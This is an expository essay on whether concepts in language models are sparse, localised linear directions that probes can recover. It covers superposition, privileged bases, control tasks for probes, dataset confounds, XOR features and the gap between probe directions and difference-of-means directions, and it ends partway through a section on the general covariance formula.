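# Are concepts in language models sparse, localised directions that linear probes can recover?

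## What would it mean for a concept to be a sparse, localised direction?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. One widely held idea, the linear representation hypothesis, is that concepts such as "this text is French" or "this statement is true" correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. If so, a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, should be able to find them. Many researchers also hope that each direction is sparse, meaning that only a few of the numbers matter, and localised, meaning that it belongs to an identifiable part of the network. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

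### Activations and probes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. The layers are connected by the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

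Inside the MLP block the vector gets longer, typically four times as long as the stream is wide. Leaving out a normalisation step, the block takes the stream vector h and computes

a = σ(W h + c)

where W is a matrix of learned weights, c a learned constant, and σ a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. A second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream, and the block adds it there. The coordinates of a are the model's neurons. The word "activation" covers both kinds of vector: it is the set of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token, and one can picture it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers.

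To build a linear probe, a researcher runs a frozen model on labelled texts (French, not French), stores the activations, and fits the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation h by a weight in w, adds up the results, and adds b. The sigmoid then converts this total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The probability rises as the activation moves in the direction of w and doesn't change when the activation moves at right angles to w. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) applies this type of probe, a logistic regression, to the residual stream.

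A concept here is a property of the input that a person can name and label. Many papers call it a feature, but that word is better kept for units that a network learns without labels. Some concepts belong to a whole passage rather than to a single token. A probe for such a concept can use the average activation over the passage, though Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) warn in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that averaging makes it impossible to distinguish a unit for French nouns from a unit for French verbs.

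### Five claims in one phrase

Someone who calls "French" a sparse, localised direction in a model may mean any of the following.

1. The concept is linearly decodable: for some w and b, a probe separates the inputs that have it from those that lack it.
2. It occupies one dimension: the difference that it makes to the activation always lies along the same line.
3. It is neuron-sparse: a few individual coordinates of the activation are enough to read it. The opposite is a distributed concept, spread over so many coordinates that no small subset suffices.
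4. It is dictionary-sparse: a few directions out of a large learned set are enough to express it, whether or not they line up with neurons.
5. It is confined to certain layers or certain tokens.

A linear probe's success cannot establish that a concept occupies one dimension, because the probe returns a single weight vector however the network represents the concept. Imagine a layer with sixteen neurons, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes, so that a red circle activates one neuron and a red square another. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, observes of a similar layout that a linear probe for "red" would succeed, although it seems wrong to say that the network has a unit for red. The probe only has to put a weight of 1 on the four red neurons and 0 on the rest. But a red circle and a red square move the activation along two unrelated axes, which the probe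 combines only because the researcher labelled both shapes as red.

Conversely, a linear probe can fail to detect a concept even when all the relevant information lies along one direction. Suppose a single coordinate stores the temperature that a text mentions, and the concept is "lukewarm". A linear probe can set only one threshold on that coordinate, so it cannot separate the middle of the range from both ends.

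Whether a probe finds a linear direction therefore depends heavily on which concept the researcher labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can easily convert one label into the other, but the conversion is an exclusive-or: a stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. A weighted sum cannot express this kind of "either, but not both" rule, so a score near 65% in such a case reflects the choice of label more than what the model has stored.

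The formal basis for the fourth claim is a dictionary of directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the activation for an input x as f(x) = A z(x). The columns of the matrix A are M directions, and z(x) lists the amount of each direction in the activation. At most K of the M amounts are nonzero. A concept is dictionary-sparse if one or a few of these amounts track it. In practice, researchers learn the directions with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few dictionary directions.

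The number of dictionary entries that represent a concept can depend on the dictionary. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a model that stores three colours and three shapes as six separate directions. A dictionary with too many entries might instead have an entry for each of the nine coloured shapes. "Red" would then be three entries, rather than the one it would be in a dictionary of the six directions, even though the model is the same.

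The evidence on the fifth claim in large models mostly shows that probes or interventions work best at particular layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites experiments in which changes to the residual stream flipped the sentiment of the output most effectively at middle layers. Lee and colleagues report another study, of a 28-layer model, in which probes and interventions for concepts including refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. These results don't establish that a concept is confined to those layers, since it may remain readable elsewhere with more errors. Strict confinement is probably unusual in the residual stream, because information persists until some layer removes it.

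Token position also matters. For factual recall, Gurnee and colleagues note evidence that MLP neurons are especially important at the last token of a multi-token name. Where a concept is represented does not determine whether it is sparse. A concept could peak sharply at layer 15 and still use every coordinate there, or it could have a dedicated neuron in each of the 28 layers.

### Rotating the axes

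Only the third claim depends on the choice of coordinates. If a layer has two coordinates and a probe reads a concept with the weight vector (1, 0), the first coordinate carries the whole concept, so the concept is as neuron-sparse as it could be. Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes the weight vector to (0.71, 0.71), and both coordinates then have equal weight.

The concept is as decodable after the rotation as before. For the activation (2, 1), the first probe computed 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. The rotation moves that activation to (0.71, 2.12), and the rotated probe computes 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 2.12, which is again 2 up to rounding. Every other input also keeps its score, so the probe's accuracy stays the same. The concept still occupies one dimension, and the only change is that the statement about individual coordinates is no longer true.

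The effect is larger in spaces the size of a real model's. After a random rotation in d dimensions, a concept direction of length 1 that lay along one coordinate is spread across all of them, with a component of about 1/√d in size along each. In a residual stream with 1,280 coordinates, that is roughly 0.03.

Rotation preserves dictionary-sparsity, provided that the dictionary rotates with the space. If (0.71, 0.71) is an entry, the rotated concept needs two neurons but only one entry. If the only entries are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), a concept on the single neuron (1, 0) needs both entries. So neither dictionary-sparsity nor sparsity over neurons implies the other.

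According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, someone who treats a model and its rotated copy as the same representation cannot meaningfully ask whether a concept is neuron-sparse, because that question requires some reason to prefer one set of axes.

### Which axes are special

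A privileged basis is a coordinate system that the architecture or training makes special, so that single coordinates may carry meaning. MLP neurons have one by construction because of the nonlinear function σ. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and undoing the rotation gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes. The network can apply a threshold at each neuron, which gives training an incentive to align useful quantities with neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this incentive does not guarantee alignment.

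No such function acts on the residual stream coordinate by coordinate. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so rotating it and building the opposite rotation into every matrix that touches it gives a model with different coordinates but identical behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect sparsity in the stream, apart from quirks of optimisation, so they trained their sparse probes on MLP neurons instead.

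Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of its 1,280 stream coordinates took extreme values at a typical layer, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. The outliers stayed when they removed the small dependence on axes in the normalisation step. The model evidently does not need its special axes, since randomly rotating the finished model barely changed its test loss of about 3.02, and models trained with random rotations built in performed as well as the original. By elimination, the researchers provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each parameter.

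A later post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, gives the reasoning behind the suspicion. If one rotates the parameters, trains, and rotates back, plain gradient descent yields the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam yields a different one. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) finds that, in a set of modern models, the outlier dimensions generally help to predict frequent tokens. A few coordinates of the residual stream are therefore meaningful, but this does not show that concepts in general line up with coordinates, and a sparse probe on the residual stream remains harder to interpret than one on neurons.

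### From local codes to superposition

Neuroscientists debated how single neurons relate to concepts long before researchers probed transformers. A local code, at one extreme, has one neuron for each stimulus. The best-known candidate is a human neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. A population code, at the other extreme, relies on the response of a whole region. In the 1980s, the connectionists Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart favoured distributed codes for artificial networks. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) summarises their view as being that all the neurons store information together, in a way that cannot be reduced to what single neurons do.

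However, "distributed" covered more than one kind of code. Olah shows this with coloured shapes borrowed from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. For four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each combination. If each colour and each shape has its own neuron instead, eight are enough. Olah calls this composition, and a probe for "red" needs just one of the eight neurons. A network could also use only four on/off neurons, which have sixteen states, one for each combination. In this dense code, a linear probe fails for most colours and shapes, because a flat boundary may not separate the states for red objects, for example, from the rest.

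The two ways of saving neurons compete. Four on/off neurons can represent either four properties that combine freely or sixteen items that occur only one at a time, but not both. A rotated code is distributed in another sense, which Olah sets aside as trivial because rotation doesn't change the geometry. This sense is the most likely to mislead someone who counts the neurons a probe uses, because the count will be high even though the layout is as simple as that of a local code.

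The idea of concepts as directions became prominent with word vectors, which assign one vector to each word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if gender were a fixed step in the space. The pattern was less consistent than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

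A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* described how a model could store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readouts for others pick up a little of it. This interference is tolerable if the features are themselves sparse in yet another sense, that each is absent from most inputs, because any two features then rarely occur together.

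Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. In that arrangement, a feature with value 1 produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the other two. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a threshold can suppress the small positive ones. The experiment shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but the inputs were synthetic, and the researchers said they were unsure how much of the geometry carries over to real models.

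Overlap also means that a concept can have two different directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the representation vector, along which a feature enters the activation, from the probe vector, which recovers it. Suppose "cat" enters along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.71, 0.71). A probe that used (1, 0) for "cat" would also respond to happy texts without cats. The probe vector (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The probe therefore needs both coordinates to separate "cat" from "happy", even though "cat" enters along only one.

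Garg and colleagues also calculate how many more dimensions a linear decoder needs than a nonlinear one. If at most k of m features are active at once, about k log(m/k) dimensions suffice for a nonlinear decoder, while a linear decoder needs close to k² log m. Ignoring constants, a linear decoder therefore needs roughly ten times as many dimensions when ten features are active per token. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so linear probes and superposition are compatible in principle.

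### The strong and the weak hypothesis

*Toy Models of Superposition* also popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis". Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version, in which the activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. The formula does not specify how much of what a model represents works this way. Smith distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features that networks use are linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are.

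Smith thinks the weak form is well supported but the strong form is much more speculative, because even many successful examples provide little evidence about cases nobody has examined. A model might also have knowledge that isn't stored as a direction. A network that plays chess needs to move knights correctly, but it could do this using many small heuristics, without representing the rule anywhere in its activations.

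Lee and colleagues find the weak form harder to deal with because one clean direction is enough to make a claim about "some" features true, and no number of failures can make it false. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle, for instance, but a defender of the weak form can answer that weekdays were never among the "some". Successes do not accumulate either, because studies can use the same label for different concepts. One study of "gender" used pairs such as king and queen, while another used sentences about nurses that invite a stereotype. A result for one model also need not hold for its successor.

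Whether the strong form is easier to refute depends on its wording. Lee and colleagues apply it to "all" features, so the weekdays are a counterexample. Smith applies it only to the "vast majority", which allows for such exceptions. Testing Smith's version would require counting a model's features, and there is no agreed definition of a feature.

They propose replacing general questions about concepts with narrower, testable claims. Each claim specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the set of inputs, and sets the tolerable error in advance. "French" is linearly represented in that setting if some choice of weights and constant keeps the probe's average error below the limit. Such a claim concerns only whether the information can be read from the activations. Lee and colleagues treat whether the model uses that information as a separate claim, and testing it requires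 intervening on the activations. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch also start with separate notions of measurement by linear probes and of intervention, then look for the conditions that connect them.

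## What does an accurate linear probe show?

To test whether a concept is linearly decodable, researchers train a probe and report its accuracy, the share of texts it classifies correctly. High accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe on a large model has thousands of weights and can often fit labels that have nothing to do with what the model represents.

### More dimensions than examples

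A linear probe can fit its training texts perfectly even when their labels are random. Suppose a researcher stores one activation h for each of 600 texts, from a model whose residual stream has 5,120 coordinates, and labels each text by flipping a coin. A probe with weight vector w and constant b fits these labels perfectly if w·h + b equals 1 for every text labelled heads and −1 for every text labelled tails. This gives 600 linear equations with 5,121 unknowns, which have a solution for every possible sequence of coin flips, barring exact coincidences among the activations. Even with twice as many texts as unknowns, a probe can classify every training text correctly for half of all possible labellings.

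Researchers therefore measure accuracy on held-out texts, which are not used in training. If a coin flip sets each text's label, the training labels give no information about the held-out ones, so a probe scores about 50% on them. But this test does not rule out every kind of memorisation. Suppose the researcher instead flips one coin for each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" has the same label wherever it occurs. A probe can learn that label from the training texts and apply it to "dog" in the held-out texts. It then scores well because the activation identifies the word, even though the label does not correspond to any concept.

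### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorise arbitrary labels. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, and predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

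| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP fits random tags almost as well as real ones. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). These results are a good reason to prefer linear probes, though a linear probe that gets 71% of random tags right is clearly memorising a lot too.

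Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Word identity helps a probe predict real tags as well as random ones, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

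*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that queries the model through a prompt instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that random tags are a flawed control, because they don't guarantee that the activations lack the relevant information. An activation that identifies the word already contains everything needed to look up its random tag, so control accuracy partly measures the model and not just the probe. Low selectivity is therefore ambiguous, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to mean that one cannot tell what the probe has used, not that the concept is absent.

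Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two models reason through questions in writing. They copied activations from the written reasoning, one at a time, into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied activation alone. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random activation that led to a correct answer above a random one that did not, which is 0.5 at chance. On questions the probe had not trained on, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

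Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control for this gives every position a fixed random label. The average selectivity against it was 0.221 for LLaMA and 0.197 for Qwen. Another control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Control probes trained on these shuffled labels scored 0.552 for LLaMA, so success rates by position explain about 0.05 of the 0.34 by which the real probes beat chance. The Qwen probe failed on at least one dataset, a set of questions about causes, where it scored 0.524 and its selectivity against the random position labels was slightly negative.

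Such a control tests only for the shortcut the researcher thought of. These two test for reliance on position, for example, but would not detect a probe that relied on the vocabulary of successful reasoning.

### Readable even in a random network

A probe can also be accurate and generalise to new inputs without revealing anything the network has learned. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed this with a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. They drew pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, converted each pair into the values of 256 random cosine functions, and passed these through a small MLP. They then trained a linear readout to recover the original pair and measured its success by R², the share of the variation in the pair that the readout accounts for. With about 100 hidden units, R² was close to 1 even when the MLP was untrained and had random weights.

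A weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions of the two original numbers can approximate almost any smooth function of them, including the numbers themselves.

Predicting the activations from the pair of numbers distinguishes the trained networks from the random one. With 1,024 hidden units, the pair accounted for 99% of the variation in the activations of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without the penalty, and about 20% in the random network. Reading the pair from the activations was essentially perfect in all three. The random network's activations form a curved sheet from which the two numbers can be read, but most of the variation comes from bends in the sheet that the readout doesn't use.

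Kutluozen and colleagues add two more tests: whether the directions along which activations vary most follow the concepts, and whether a probe still works under changed conditions, such as a different drawing style. Six pretrained vision models fell between the two extremes. The first test is harder to interpret for language models, because the activation for one token has to store many things at once and no single concept could account for most of its variation. Kutluozen and colleagues also note that a concept stored faithfully along a curve would score low.

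### Naming the model, layer, concept and dataset

Lee and colleagues write their proposal for testable claims as an inequality. For a given model, location, concept y and distribution D of inputs, some W and b must satisfy

E[ loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ] ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation for input x, E is the average over inputs drawn from D, and ε is the tolerable error. If the loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, the left-hand side is simply 1 minus the accuracy, so ε = 0.05 demands an accuracy of 95%.

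Lee and colleagues call this a claim about formation, as opposed to use. Formation can change without affecting use. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed components that feed a toxicity probe in the model Gemma-2-2B. The probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the predicted next token did not change for any prompt.

The inequality is a weak condition, since even the random network in the simulation would satisfy it. It is also easier to support than to refute, because one weight vector that works on held-out texts is enough to support it, while a failed probe may only mean that better training was needed to find one. Its main merit is that it keeps readers from mistaking a result from one setting for a result about another.

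The result can depend on which concept is tested. With ε = 0.05, the Othello network passes for "my stone" against "your stone" but fails for "black" against "white". Relations between words vary in a similar way. Lee and colleagues describe work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found a linear map from the activation for a country to the activation for its capital, but found no such map for companies and their chief executives. The linear relations tended to be those whose members often occur together in the training data. Whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linearity is still unknown.

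The direction found for a concept can change when the model is trained further. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. They compared the directions in successive versions of the Olmo3 models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Between the base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers, the similarity was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Later training barely changed the direction, and the similarity stayed at 0.998 or higher.

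### Middle layers and the last layer

Much of the theory behind linear directions applies only to the final layer. There, the model gives each possible next token a score by multiplying the activation h by a vector u for that token, and turns the scores into probabilities. It follows that

log( P(king) / P(queen) ) = h · (u_king − u_queen)

The odds of "king" over "queen" therefore depend on the final activation's position along a single direction, and training has to arrange final activations so that positions along such directions give the right odds. Activations in earlier layers still pass through attention and MLP blocks, so we can't conclude from this argument that those layers also represent concepts as directions.

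Experiments nevertheless tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. In the studies of sentiment that Lee and colleagues cite, results get worse again towards the last layers. Linear probes can recover information about times and places by about halfway through the network, and their accuracy improves little after that. One plausible reason is that the last layers prepare the next token, and properties of the whole passage, such as its tone, may no longer matter for that. This would explain why information fades near the end, but not why it was linear in the first place. Lee and colleagues list the mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

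The pattern also has many exceptions. Palit and colleagues found, for each concept, the layer where the average probe score rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 14 of 26 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 1 of 16 for truthfulness and layer 14 for toxicity. The layer with the steepest rise may not be the one with the highest accuracy, but the models differ enough to cast doubt on a general rule such as "truth is in the middle".

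Training forty probes and reporting the score from the best layer also overstates accuracy, because the highest score is partly due to chance. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this.

### Which token to read

A passage has an activation at every token, but researchers often read only the last one, which can be misleading. Heidari and colleagues found that scores at the last token in Nemotron3-49B separated tests from conversations in the earliest layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8 that then fell to around chance. When averaged over all tokens, the scores separated the two groups in the middle layers as well, so the early peak was partly a result of reading only the last token.

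Models can also represent concepts at tokens that have little meaning of their own. Curt Tigges and colleagues found that models represent the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks as well as on words such as "awful". A probe that reads only the emotive words would miss the information at punctuation marks, and averaging over all tokens would dilute it.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined how a concept's score varies from token to token. A token's score was the dot product of its activation and the concept's direction. Scores for tokens inside passages or image regions labelled with the concept overlapped heavily with scores for tokens from examples that lack it. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of those that did not. The reliable evidence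 was in a small group of extremely high scores, called SuperActivators.

Detecting concepts from these extreme tokens alone gave F1 scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45 on three text datasets. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The best alternative method scored 0.55, 0.58 and 0.35, and a probe that read only the last token scored 0.42, 0.45 and 0.21. Performance declined when tokens beyond the top 5–10% of scores for the concept were included.

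Goldberg and colleagues propose a mechanism that involves attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens. Suppose a head looks for a concept and also writes along that concept's direction. If s_i is the score of token i, the head changes it to

s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j

where λ is the strength of the head, and α_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. These shares are proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j), with γ setting how sharply the head focuses, so tokens with high scores attend mostly to one another. Take a text with one token at 2, one at 1 and ten at 0, and set λ and γ to 1. After one step the scores are about 3.62, 1.87 and 0.25. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.75, and the gap below them from 1 to 1.62. Repeated over several layers, this pulls a few tokens away from the rest. With enough repetitions, attention settles on the most extreme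 tokens and the differences among the high scores even out in relative terms, but the authors argue that real models stop well before then.

Some of the overlap may come from the labels. If an annotator marks a whole sentence as joyful, "the" and "of" count as joyful tokens, and a low score on them is not really the model's error. Whether or not the labels are the cause, a probe can be inaccurate on individual tokens even when the concept is easy to detect in the passage as a whole.

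### Labels that come with a dataset

When the positive and negative examples come from different sources, a probe can succeed by recognising the source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction from rules, induction from observed patterns, and abduction (choosing the best explanation). For each kind, they took 250 questions from a different benchmark. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions.

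Probes trained on shuffled labels did far worse, so memorisation does not explain the result, even though the probe had 750 examples in 5,120 dimensions. But every deductive question came from one benchmark, every inductive question from another and every abductive question from a third. Each label therefore identifies both a type of reasoning and a benchmark, and no probe trained on these data can separate the two. The benchmarks also differed in topic and wording, and one offered two answer options while the other two offered four.

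Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to subtract from the activations whatever the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response could predict. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the task. But accuracy would have fallen this far even if the model represented each kind of reasoning separately. Each benchmark corresponds to one kind of reasoning, so subtracting a benchmark's average activation also subtracts the average for that kind of reasoning, which leaves almost no difference for a linear probe to detect. They acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and leave for later a test that would subtract only the number of options and the length. The experiment shows that the 100% accuracy is not evidence for separate representations of reasoning, but it does not show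 that such representations are absent.

The evaluation-awareness study has a milder version of the same problem. Heidari and colleagues derived their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that presented the user as a real person in one prompt and an AI evaluator in the other, which keeps differences in topic out of the direction. However, they tested it on real user conversations and benchmark questions, which also differ in style and subject. The direction did better than random directions, but that comparison can't show which of these differences it picks up.

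A cleaner design draws every class from one source in the same format, so that the concept is the only systematic difference between classes. It is also the hardest design to arrange for broad concepts such as reasoning.

### Exclusive-or combinations

Exclusive-or (XOR) combinations of concepts pose a deeper problem, even when the data are clean. It might be useful for a model to represent whether a text contains "Alice" and whether it contains "not", but there is no obvious use in representing whether it contains exactly one of them.

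*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on LessWrong, describes an experiment on this example. The dataset consisted of statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Half contained "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes read the activation at the final full stop in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. They detected "Alice", "not" and the XOR of the two with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements, although the researcher who ran the experiment had set out to prove that this would not happen.

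A probe for the XOR has to beat 75% rather than 50%, because a probe that can read both concepts can also compute whether "Alice" or "not" is present. That answer matches the XOR in three cases out of four and is wrong only when both are present. Probes cannot read XORs everywhere. In the comments, another researcher reports a preliminary attempt with a different model and product reviews, in which probes exceeded 90% on the separate concepts but never exceeded 75% on the XOR. Commenters who tested the small model Pythia-70m found a score above 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

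One explanation treats the XOR as a by-product. Write a and b for the two concepts, each 0 or 1. Then

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

A probe that can read a and b needs only a trace of the product ab to compute the sum a + b − 2ab. Such a trace arises whenever the activation for "Alice" is slightly but consistently different in texts with "not", for example because the two concepts compete for the same attention heads. If the trace has size 0.01, the probe can multiply it by −200 to get the last term. This works as long as the noise along that direction is smaller than the trace, and a space with thousands of dimensions has many directions to try. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives this some support by proving that randomly initialised networks are very likely to compute such products (logical ANDs) for all pairs of features.

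However, a control experiment in the post gives evidence against pure chance. After the weights within each part of LLaMA-2-13B were shuffled, which destroys what the model has learned, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but no longer exceeded 75% on the XOR. So training helped make the combination separable, and the high-dimensional space was not enough by itself. A commenter's simulation with small random networks gave a mixed result, because XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each concept, which may also be true of activations in real transformers.

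The XOR directions that training adds could be useful to the model. With directions for a, b and a XOR b, later layers can compute any logical function of the two concepts as a weighted sum, so it might help to compute many combinations early. XORs with "not" have a particularly clear use, because the truth of a statement about a city's location is the XOR of "contains not" and "the city is in that country". This explanation is less convincing for XORs with "Alice", and combining every concept with every other would soon exhaust the model's capacity, since N concepts have about 2^N possible XORs. Commenters on the post tend to think that a few combinations are useful and the rest are interference.

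If the XOR of two concepts, *a* and *b*, were as prominent as the concepts themselves, ordinary probes should fail badly on new kinds of text. Suppose a probe for *a* is trained only on texts in which *b* is 0. On those texts, *a* and *a* XOR *b* are identical, so the probe gives both directions equal weight, and its score is *a* + (*a* XOR *b*) = 2*a*. On texts in which *b* is 1, *a* XOR *b* equals 1 − *a*, so the score is *a* + (1 − *a*) = 1 whatever *a* is, and accuracy would drop to chance.

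In the experiment, a probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, though transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was much less reliable. The transfer from "Alice" to "Bob" probably worked because the XOR of "not" and "Alice" accounts for much less variation in the activations than either feature does. "Not" and "Alice" lay roughly along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. A probe's accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because training can rescale a weak direction until it separates the classes as well as a strong one.

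## Why do two accurate probes for one concept point in different directions?

Researchers who want a direction for a concept usually either train a probe and take its weight vector, or compute the difference-of-means direction, which is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. These directions can differ greatly even when the activation has only two coordinates, the concept occupies a single line, the data are plentiful and nobody has made a mistake. Training can amplify weak directions, so the probe's weight vector may point far from the direction along which the concept changes the activation.

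### Cancelling an unrelated property

Suppose the activation for a statement is

h = y(1, 0) + s(0.6, 0.8) + noise

where y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is some unrelated property, such as how formal the statement is. Half of the statements are true. Formality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, whether or not the statement is true, and the noise is normal with variance 0.1 in each coordinate.

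True statements have an average activation of (1, 0) and false ones an average of (−1, 0), so the difference-of-means direction, δ, is (2, 0). Truth changes the activation only along this direction. But a probe along δ uses only the first coordinate, which equals y + 0.6s plus noise. The formality term, 0.6s, often outweighs the truth term, y, so the probe classifies only about 79% of statements correctly.

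The second coordinate equals 0.8s plus noise, so on its own it contains no information about truth. But it measures formality well, so a probe can use it to correct the first coordinate. Subtracting three-quarters of the second coordinate from the first cancels s and leaves y plus noise. The best weight vector, about (0.81, −0.59) when scaled to length 1, subtracts slightly less than this because the second coordinate also adds noise. It is about 99.5% accurate, and its cosine similarity with δ is 0.81, an angle of 36 degrees.

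### The general formula

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within a class, and assume it is the same for both classes. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries measure how strongly two coordinates vary together. In the example, the variances are 1.54 and 2.66, and the covariance is 1.92.

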